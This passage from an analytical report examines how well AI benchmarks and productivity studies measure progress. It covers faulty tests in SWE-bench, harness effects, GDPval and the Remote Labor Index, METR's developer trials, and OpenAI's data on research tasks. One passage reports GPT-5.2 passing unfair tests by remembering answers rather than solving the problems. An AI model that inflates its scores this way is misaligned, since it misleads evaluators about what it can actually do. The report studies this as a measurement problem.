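The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that accept only one way of writing the solution. In a task from pylint, a program that looks for errors in Python code, the tests load a function called `get_annotation`, a name which does not appear in the task description. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name will fail before the tests check what the function does. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for behaviour missing from the description, as in the SymPy example, and 5.1% had other faults.

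These roughly 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and someone looking only at those scores could easily have concluded that the models' progress was slowing.

A model can exceed this ceiling, however, if it remembers the answers to tasks with unfair tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. Overly strict tests therefore favour models that have seen the solution over those that work the problem out.

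METR's merge study seems to contradict the audit. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found an acceptable change for only one task. The results differ partly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, whereas METR's maintainers judged particular changes, which may have had faults of their own. OpenAI also audited only tasks that were difficult for o3, and METR's sample is small. If the tests had wrongly rejected a good change in 15% of such tasks, METR would still have had about a 7% chance of finding at most one among the 27.

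OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too in July 2026. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

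Some of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro raise scores, because tests that check too little can pass bad work. The engineers thought this was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-led review put the figure at 4.1%. Most of the other broken tasks had overly strict tests or incomplete or misleading descriptions, so on balance the faults probably penalise good work more often than they reward bad work. OpenAI has an interest in blaming benchmarks for its models' failures, but it also reported the faults that raise their scores.

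### How the harness moves a score

Even with perfect tests, a score would depend on the harness. Gorinova and colleagues illustrate how much with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Its leaderboard lists Claude Opus 4.6 in nine harnesses, five of which are shown here.

| Harness | Tasks completed by Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 79.8% |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7% |
| Droid | 69.9% |
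| Terminus 2 | 62.9% |
| Claude Code | 58.0% |

The 22-point gap between the first and last rows is as large as some gaps between model generations, and the lowest score came from the harness made by the model's own developer. However, the comparison is not a controlled experiment, because different organizations built the harnesses and some may have tuned them on these tasks. All of the position paper's authors work at Tessl, which sells tools for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in showing that performance depends on more than the model. The paper also cites reports of smaller effects, of 4 to 10 points, when developers ran Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified in a custom harness instead of a standard one.

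Running every model in the same harness would still not be entirely fair, because a harness can suit one model better than another. Running each model in the harness its users would choose is more realistic, but it compares whole products. Artificial Analysis (2026) does this in its Coding Agent Index, where GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code both scored 62 in September, which does not mean that the two models are equally good at coding. Gorinova and colleagues want leaderboards to require that each entry state the exact harness version and include at least one extra run that changes something other than the model.

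### Work that people grade

Tests are of little use for judging a sales brochure or an architect's drawing, so two benchmarks have people compare such work with a professional's version. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. The Remote Labor Index (RLI), by the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had sold on Upwork.

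| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 240, from real freelance work |
| Usual output | Documents and spreadsheets | 3D models, designs, video, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Question for the judges | Which of the two results is better, or are they equal? | Is the AI's result at least as good, so that a reasonable client would accept it? |
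| Score | Share of wins and ties | Share of acceptable results |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 47% | 2.5% |
| Best score in 2026 | 74% (February) | 15.8% (July) |

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a GDPval task in which an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote for a customer. The AI receives the request and a price list, looks up the relevant health standards online and produces a spreadsheet. An expert then compares it with one made by a professional.

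When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or drew 47% of these comparisons, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2. Because this figure is a difference between two models, it can't be compared directly with the earlier 47% and 74%.

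A GDPval score of 50% means the AI is roughly as good as the professional. Ties count towards the score, so if experts found the two equally good overall and called 14% of the comparisons a tie, the AI would win 43% and score 57%. The judges are not very consistent, however. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which summarises criticism by the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that human experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a subset of the tasks.

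One RLI client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a differently cut stone, delivered as a 3D model with realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that Claude Fable 5 made a far better ring than earlier models did, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude and a client would not have accepted it. Fable 5 nonetheless has the highest score so far at 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

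In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three evaluators rate each result as failing, meeting or exceeding the standard, and the majority decides. The paper reports 94.4% agreement, much higher than the figure for GDPval, but this doesn't show how reliably evaluators recognise the rare good result. Nearly all the early results failed, and two evaluators who each approved 3% of the projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time.

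Better set-ups account for some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8%. The first agents had a limit of one hour and $30 per project. The newest ones have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticises the work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both ran in Claude Code with these additions, although Fable 5, whose output costs more, had a budget of $150 instead of $50.

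Paying people to judge every result is slow, so the Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge. The researchers adjusted it to match human verdicts on four earlier systems, which had passed 3.3% of the time. It approved far too many projects from newer models, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's when people approved 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's when people approved 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive AI-generated picture of a bathroom along with a malformed 3D model. The judge would have had to open the 3D file in the right program to notice the problem, and current agents are weak at that kind of work. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order.

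### Why the two scores are so far apart

The 74% and 15.8% come from different models, but that can't explain the gap, because GPT-5.2 alone shows a larger one. It won or drew 71% of the comparisons on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting, and completed 2.5% of the RLI projects at a medium setting.

Brand and Burnham suggest two reasons: the RLI's projects are longer, and models are weak with images and other media. The Center for AI Safety's data count against the first, because success within the RLI does not fall as projects get longer and, if anything, rises slightly. For the same reason, the researchers could not calculate a useful time horizon. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or try out a fast-moving game.

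The kind of output is a better explanation. An AI can write a report or fill in a spreadsheet using text and code, which it handles best. To make a usable 3D model, it has to operate specialised software and notice when something looks wrong. In the RLI's early results, 45.6% of the failures involved poor, sometimes childish quality, 35.7% involved incomplete work and 17.6% involved broken or wrong files. The successes were mostly in audio, image generation, report writing and finding data.

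GDPval and the RLI also set different pass marks. A GDPval expert who dislikes both spreadsheets still has to choose one or call a tie, so mediocre work can win. On the RLI, a result that no client would accept should fail even if it comes close to the professional's. It is also unclear how often a second freelancer would pass the RLI. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had accepted, but the RLI score isn't corrected for how often human work would fail. If a second professional met the standard on 60% of the projects, Fable 5's 15.8% would be about a quarter of the human level rather than a sixth.

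Both benchmarks supply all the necessary information at the start, so neither tests whether the AI can find out what the job requires. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) designed *GDPx*, SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, to be harder, and the best model scored 12% in November. In a finance task that Under30CEO describes, the AI has to find the facts about a company takeover in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, where the output is mostly text and numbers, so weakness with images can't fully explain the low scores. A high score on GDPval shows that a model can write a good document from a complete brief, but an employee often has to assemble the brief first.

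GDPval nevertheless covers an unusually wide range of work. A DeepLearning.AI article, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, describes a study in which Zora Wang and colleagues matched 43 agent benchmarks to official descriptions of American jobs. GDPval covered 47.8% of the work activities that people do on a computer, more than any other benchmark in the study. Most of the others focused on software.

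### Which way the errors push

Some of these faults raise a score above what the AI could deliver in practice, and others lower it. Their effect on the trend depends on whether they affect old and new models equally.

| Fault | Effect on the measured level | Effect on the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Tests ignore documentation and code quality | Too high | No clear effect so far |
| Tests miss functional errors | Too high | Unknown |
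| Tests reject correct work | Too low | Too flat near the maximum |
| Models have seen the answers | Too high | Too steep if newer models have seen more |
| The harness is poor | Too low | Jumps when the harness improves |
| An AI judge matches people only on older models | Too high for new models | Too steep |
| The task supplies all the information | Too high as a guide to whole jobs | Unknown |

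The errors in SWE-bench Verified scores partly offset each other, but the scores are still not a fair estimate of finished work. Strict tests could have lowered them by at most about 16 points. METR's maintainers lowered them by 24 points, even after a correction for the maintainers' own strictness, and they reviewed only tasks that the models had passed.

Test scores in METR's sample rose by about 27 points a year, so that 24-point gap corresponds to ten or eleven months of progress. If maintainers' verdicts follow test scores with a roughly constant delay, a forecast based on the tests would predict the right rate of progress but be about a year too early. METR's data are compatible with a constant delay, but the latest model they cover is from September 2025, so they can't show whether the delay has changed since then.

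The AI judge on the RLI exaggerated the improvement between the earlier systems and Opus 4.8. The score from human raters rose about two and a half times, from 3.3% to 8.3%, while the judge's score rose about sixfold. Because the judge ranked the models almost correctly, nobody would have noticed the exaggeration without human ratings of the new models.

Scores from human judges have also risen quickly. On GDPval, the best result rose from 47% to 74% in under five months. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks and found broad, continuous improvement rather than sudden jumps in a few areas. Automatic grading therefore can't account for all of the measured progress. It does make AI look closer to producing finished work than it is. In the one case where researchers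 checked an AI judge against people on newer models, the AI judge also made progress look faster.

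## Do more capable agents make people faster?

METR's staff allowed 42 minutes for making one of the agent's changes fit to merge, but that covers only the repair. A developer who uses an agent also has to explain the job and find out what is wrong with the result, and how long these steps take determines whether a better agent saves any time.

### When handing over a task pays

Suppose a task takes a developer T minutes by hand. Instructing an agent takes a minutes, checking its work takes c minutes, and the agent succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the developer does the task by hand after all. The expected time with AI is

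a + c + (1 − p)T

If a one-hour task needs 5 minutes of instruction and 15 of checking, an agent that succeeds half the time reduces the expected time to 50 minutes. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time raises it to 65, so the developer would be faster without it. The agent saves time only if its success rate p is greater than (a + c)/T, which here is one in three.

If another developer knows the code well enough to do the same task in 20 minutes, even a perfect agent saves no time, because instructing it and checking its work also take 20 minutes. An agent that speeds up newcomers can therefore slow down experts.

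The formula also shows how much a longer time horizon helps. The next table applies METR's curve, with its typical slope of 0.6, to the one-hour task. Instruction and checking still take 20 minutes.

| Agent's 50% horizon | Success on a one-hour task | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 50 minutes |
| 4 hours | 77% | 34 minutes |
| 12 hours | 90% | 26 minutes |
| 40 hours | 96% | 22 minutes |

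Lengthening the horizon from 12 hours to 40 saves only about four minutes, and no improvement in p can bring the total below 20 minutes. A longer horizon saves more time on longer jobs. Suppose a job takes eight hours by hand, and instructing and checking take 80 minutes. With a one-hour horizon, the agent would nearly always fail, and the job would take an expected 8 hours and 12 minutes. With a 12-hour horizon, it would take about 4 hours and 40 minutes. Real savings would probably be smaller, since METR measured its success rates on tidy tasks scored by a program.

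The formula leaves out errors that the developer misses. If one accepted change in 20 contains a fault that later takes four hours to fix, the repairs add an average of 12 minutes per accepted change, and someone else may have to make them. On the other hand, the formula treats every failed attempt as worthless. If a failed attempt leaves only 30 minutes of work instead of 60, the agent that succeeds a quarter of the time reduces the expected time to 42.5 minutes rather than raising it to 65.

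It also leaves out the time the agent spends running. A developer who waits for the agent loses all of that time, but one who works on something else may lose very little.

### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues measured the total time directly, in work done between February and June 2025. The 16 developers completed 246 tasks in total, averaging two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI before a coin flip determined whether they could use it. This order kept them from reshaping a task to suit the AI once they knew they had it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

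The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks with AI were slightly harder by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% slowdown estimate corrects for this and has a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That interval is wide and only narrowly excludes zero, so the trial is reasonable evidence of a slowdown in this setting but leaves its size uncertain.

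Beforehand, the developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They misjudged AI's effect on how long tasks took, even though they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

To see how the developers spent their time, the researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and analysed the 74 recordings that met their standards. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts, and their screens were idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

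Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers knew their projects very well, which makes T small. The AI was unreliable, performed badly on large, old projects (over a million lines of code on average), and lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, all of which lower p. The developers were also too optimistic about AI, so they probably used it on tasks where it was unlikely to save time.

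The researchers found evidence against six other explanations, including outdated models, cheating and an unfamiliar editor. The evidence on nine more was unclear, including lack of practice. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours with it. With only 16 developers, these comparisons are suggestive at most.

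The result was measured with tools that developers have since replaced. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour. The paper says that more reliable AI could speed up the same people on the same projects.

### Why a second trial could not settle it

In August 2025, METR began a new trial to test whether later tools made developers faster. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues published the estimates in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* and explained why they did not trust them.

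| Developers | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them in the later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear speedup. There is better evidence that something changed between the trials. A rough calculation, assuming the first two estimates are independent, gives about a one in forty chance of a shift this large if nothing had really changed. But the ten who came back may not be typical of the original sixteen.

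The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants told METR (2026) that they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing more tempting.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer withholds those two tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

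The missing developers probably bias the estimate in the same direction, because those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. METR therefore thinks its figures are likely a lower bound on the speedup. The earlier trial may have had a milder form of the problem. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* is a participant's account of holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

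Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. If an agent runs for 40 minutes while the developer spends 10 minutes on that task and 30 on another, the developer might reasonably report either 10 minutes or 40. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of those tasks.

METR nevertheless thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before. It bases this on interviews with participants as well as the raw results, and calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the change. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers in the first trial also liked AI while it was slowing them down. The shift among the returning developers is a better reason to agree with METR, especially since a bias probably hides part of their speedup.

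### Agents compared with copilots

Most developers already have some AI help, so two trials have compared an agent with a copilot, an assistant that leaves the developer in control. Neither trial included people working without AI.

In a study by Chen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, students got 60% of tasks right with the agent OpenHands and 25% with GitHub Copilot. No students completed either data-analysis problem with Copilot, but some did with OpenHands.

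For the tasks they solved, students spent an average of 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent and 25.1 minutes with the copilot. The first figure covers reading the agent's output and writing instructions, roughly c and a in the formula. With the agent's running time included, the total was 27.9 minutes, slightly more than with the copilot. The agent therefore made these students faster only if they had something else to do while it worked.

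The comparison covers only correct solutions. Students using the agent solved some problems that nobody solved with the copilot, so the agent might have looked even better on identical tasks. However, the students had never used an agent before, and three of the four researchers have ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands.

*From Assistants to Agents* (Appelt and Glauben, 2026) compared Copilot's Ask mode, which answers questions, with its Agent mode, which carries out the work. In the trial, 24 developers did tasks in existing code that was new to them. The tasks took 61.7% less time on average with Agent mode. The code was not significantly more correct, though a trial this small could easily miss a moderate improvement.

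Agents have an advantage on unfamiliar code, because T is large for someone who first has to learn the code. In METR's first trial, the developers already knew the code. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the two results to estimate how much an agent would help an expert in their own project.

### Less effort can feel like less time

Both trials of agents also found that using one made the work feel easier. In Appelt and Glauben's trial, scores on a standard workload questionnaire fell by 57.4%. The Carnegie Mellon students reported less mental effort, although their measured times were no shorter. If people judge speed partly by how hard they had to work, this could explain some of the gap between felt and measured speed. Becker and colleagues considered a similar idea, that developers trade speed for ease, but their evidence for it was unclear.

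The gap matters because self-reports are the most common evidence on developer productivity, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's use of such tools. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of surveyed developers said that AI tools had made them more productive. The same study's logs showed that AI users typed more characters over time, but developers who did not use AI also showed a smaller increase. More typing does not show that anyone finished a job sooner, so the logs neither confirm nor refute the survey.

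Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026 and, looking back, by 1.3 in March 2025. They expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind, and METR gives reasons to suspect that the overall figures are too high. The same caution applies to Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity.

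Value also differs from speed. Someone who uses AI to take on a more useful project may double the value of a week's work without finishing any task faster. The 2025 trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it doesn't show that they are still wrong by as much. Selection problems in METR's second trial leave open whether the gap between the perceived and actual effects on speed has closed.

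### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to give up AI or remember how long a task took. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a medium-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

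The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Only part of this increase was due to AI. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to other developers at the company whose use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. A small part of that gain came when developers started using AI, and most of it built up with further use.

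Even this figure is uncertain, because the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. A developer with a busy month ahead may use AI more because there is more to do. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using the tools, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, but neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

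A public target also gives people a reason to split one change into several. This probably did not happen on a large scale, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers submitted more new features and bug fixes as well as more routine changes. Longer hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

The results differed by the age of the code. Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, which is compatible with no effect. METR's developers had been slower with AI on projects averaging ten years old. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. Still, an average across a company can hide places where AI hardly helps.

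The number of changes needing review grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company coped by letting AI do more of the checking. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person commented fell from about 39% to 21%.

This lowers c in the formula, which saves time immediately but may let more errors through. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, but that measure doesn't capture faults nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain.

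AI agents may not fully explain the lighter reviews. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories where agents were active. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in repositories without agents.

### More code, few more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gain from lines of code through to published software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year could have included people who were secretly using AI too.

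The table shows the change in weekly activity 21 to 30 weeks after developers started using each kind of tool. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a published version of the program. The last column counts only the agent's own work, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Agent working alongside the developer | Agent working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
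| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not reported |

Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of the three tools and report increases of 180% in commits and 30% in releases. The totals are not quite comparable because the figure for releases excludes agents working alone. Without those agents, commits still rise by 145%, almost five times the increase in releases.

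The effect on releases also appears mainly among users of Claude Code, whose releases rose by 29%. The estimates for OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's own agent are close to zero. Claude Code may be better, or it may attract developers who get more out of any tool, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

This is not a randomized trial, so people may also adopt a tool just when they are about to work harder. To test for this, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a popular tool without AI. Their commits rose by about 23% in the long run, compared with 109% for developers who adopted agents that work alongside them. Even if the whole Docker increase came from extra effort rather than the tool, most of the AI effect on commits would remain.

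These data are also more direct evidence on whether better models help. Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release and followed them as Anthropic released new models. The increase in their commits was stable under Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then grew sharply when Opus 4.5 came out. There was no such rise among early users of Copilot's autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change during the period.

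He et al. tried to separate the effect of the same model releases from growing use at their company and could not. When they tested a false release date in August 2025, a month with no new model, the effect appeared as large as for the real releases. Use was rising so steeply that any date would have seemed to have an effect. Following a fixed group of early adopters avoids part of this problem, but they too may have changed how they used the tool late in 2025. It is therefore plausible but not established that better models raise coding activity, and the evidence concerns commits, not software releases.

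To explain why the gain shrinks on the way to a release, Demirer and colleagues propose that each stage needs both the output of the stage before and human work, and that one cannot easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, a low value. If the two inputs mattered equally to begin with, a single stage with this elasticity would produce

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

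where X is the code coming in, H is human work and Y is the stage's output, all starting at 1. Doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it any further than that. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration, but the ceiling exists for any weights as long as the inputs are such poor substitutes.

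### Speed, output and finished products

Studies of the same technology can therefore report a slowdown, a doubling or almost no change without contradicting each other. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 indicators of productivity or related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants and found that a typical study used five.

Two of these indicators diverged sharply in METR's first trial. When developers could use AI, they took 19% longer but wrote 47% more lines of code relative to the task's expected length. Measured by lines of code alone, this would look like a large gain. The extra code might include useful tests or features, or it might be a longer way of doing the same job, and a line count doesn't distinguish between the two.

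Speed trials also keep the list of tasks fixed, but people change which tasks they do when they have AI. Suppose a developer uses AI to build a small tool in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The developer would probably not have built the tool without AI, so the time saved is probably less than nine hours. Epoch AI therefore treats the time that AI-made output would have taken by hand as an upper bound on the time saved.

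Finishing a product also takes a lot of work besides programming. If a feature takes 40 hours, 16 of them programming, halving the programming time cuts the total by only 20%. Even that saving can disappear if programmers produce changes faster than their colleagues can review them, because each change then waits longer.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found this pattern at 718 companies, with data up to March 2026. After a company adopted agents, its developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, but the number of issues and larger features that the companies completed did not rise significantly. It may have risen slightly, but the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. The issues did not seem to get bigger either, so a change in their size is unlikely to have hidden a gain.

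Review was the bottleneck. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) reports that, in the study, the average time from submitting a change to merging it grew by 49%, and the share of changes that reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled. Most of these companies had some form of AI review, but it was used on only 10.8% of pull requests, compared with 84% by the end of the period at the company that He and colleagues studied. That company may have avoided the bottleneck because it handed so much of the reviewing to AI, but any harm from doing so would appear only if undetected errors surfaced later.

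Demirer and colleagues also examined the release and use of new apps in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not, and a growing share had almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for their own use, so these data would miss any time saved there.

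## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to research inside AI companies?

Research is harder to call finished than software, which is finished once someone releases it, even if few people use it. An experiment can fail for uninteresting reasons, and it may take weeks of costly computation to learn whether an idea for training a better model works. AI companies still give agents a growing share of this work, and in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all let outsiders see some of the results.

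### Why progress might stay with checkable tasks

AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve their models. A model attempts the same problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely. The method works best when the scores are correct and take little time and computing power to produce. If a set of tests runs in a minute, one computer can produce 1,440 scores a day. If an experiment takes a week, the same computer produces only one a week, and that score may be misleading because bugs and luck can make a good idea look bad or a bad idea look good.

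People can score work that programs can't, but they are slow and often disagree, and a model may learn what impresses them instead of what works. Research involves many decisions that programs can't score, such as which question to ask, whether a surprising result is real and when to give up. Test scores could therefore keep rising quickly while agents improve more slowly at research.

Such a split may exist even among tasks that programs can score. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability around the time that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, came into use. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But it had only about a year of WeirdML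 results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a real change.

Training on checkable tasks could still help with research, since much research consists of ordinary technical work. A model that has learned to find faults using tests may also find them in an experiment without tests.

METR's judgment tasks of November 2026 tested the other part of research, where a program can't check the work. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because both results come from a single point in time, they don't show whether the models' judgment is barely improving or improving as fast as their coding from a much lower start. To find out, the same raters would have to assess several generations of models on the same tasks.

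### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks at the company on their own. The rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

Researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so these tasks are not a random sample of research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if agents consistently completed 60% of routine tasks and 20% of difficult ones, increasing the routine share of delegated work from 10% to 65% would raise the overall success rate from 24%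 to 46%, almost exactly the increase that OpenAI observed.

A shift that large in seven months seems unlikely, and the habit may have changed in the opposite direction. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers the company's previous report, researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks over the first eight months of the year. If tasks of a given length also became harder, the success rates understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI could separate the two effects by running its October agents on a sample of tasks from March.

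The results also differ greatly between kinds of work, which the average does not show. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with two from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

| Kind of work | Completed by agents on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
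| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

Ease of checking does not fully explain these results. A program can test whether serving code runs, gives the right output and is fast enough, yet serving code is in the bottom row. Agents did far better at answering technical questions, even though a person often has to judge the answers. The difference may come from the size of the jobs, because OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work does not hold their length constant. Serving code may also have to fit into a large system with unwritten conventions. Large projects and unwritten knowledge were among the likely reasons that AI slowed down the open-source developers in METR's study.

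According to the row on environments, an agent at OpenAI can sometimes build an environment for evaluating models, which is largely a programming job once someone has decided what to measure. In METR's test, by contrast, the models had to make that decision themselves, and they produced nothing METR could use.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents need close supervision because work that looks finished can require substantial correction. Success rates can also measure different things. OpenAI's November figures are for work done without help. In the September data, Fortune (2026) reports, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents between four and eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The same task can therefore be a success under one measure and a failure under the other, though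 the difference may hardly matter to a researcher who typed a single correction.

### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, converts data of this kind into time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini 4 Argon. The chart resembles OpenAI's but covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure growth.

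Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the horizons that benchmarks would predict. Among the models that METR has tested, five points on the index corresponded to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. This method gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as the company's figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long as its figure. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the horizon by more than a hundredfold. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either the scenario or the METR trend would predict.

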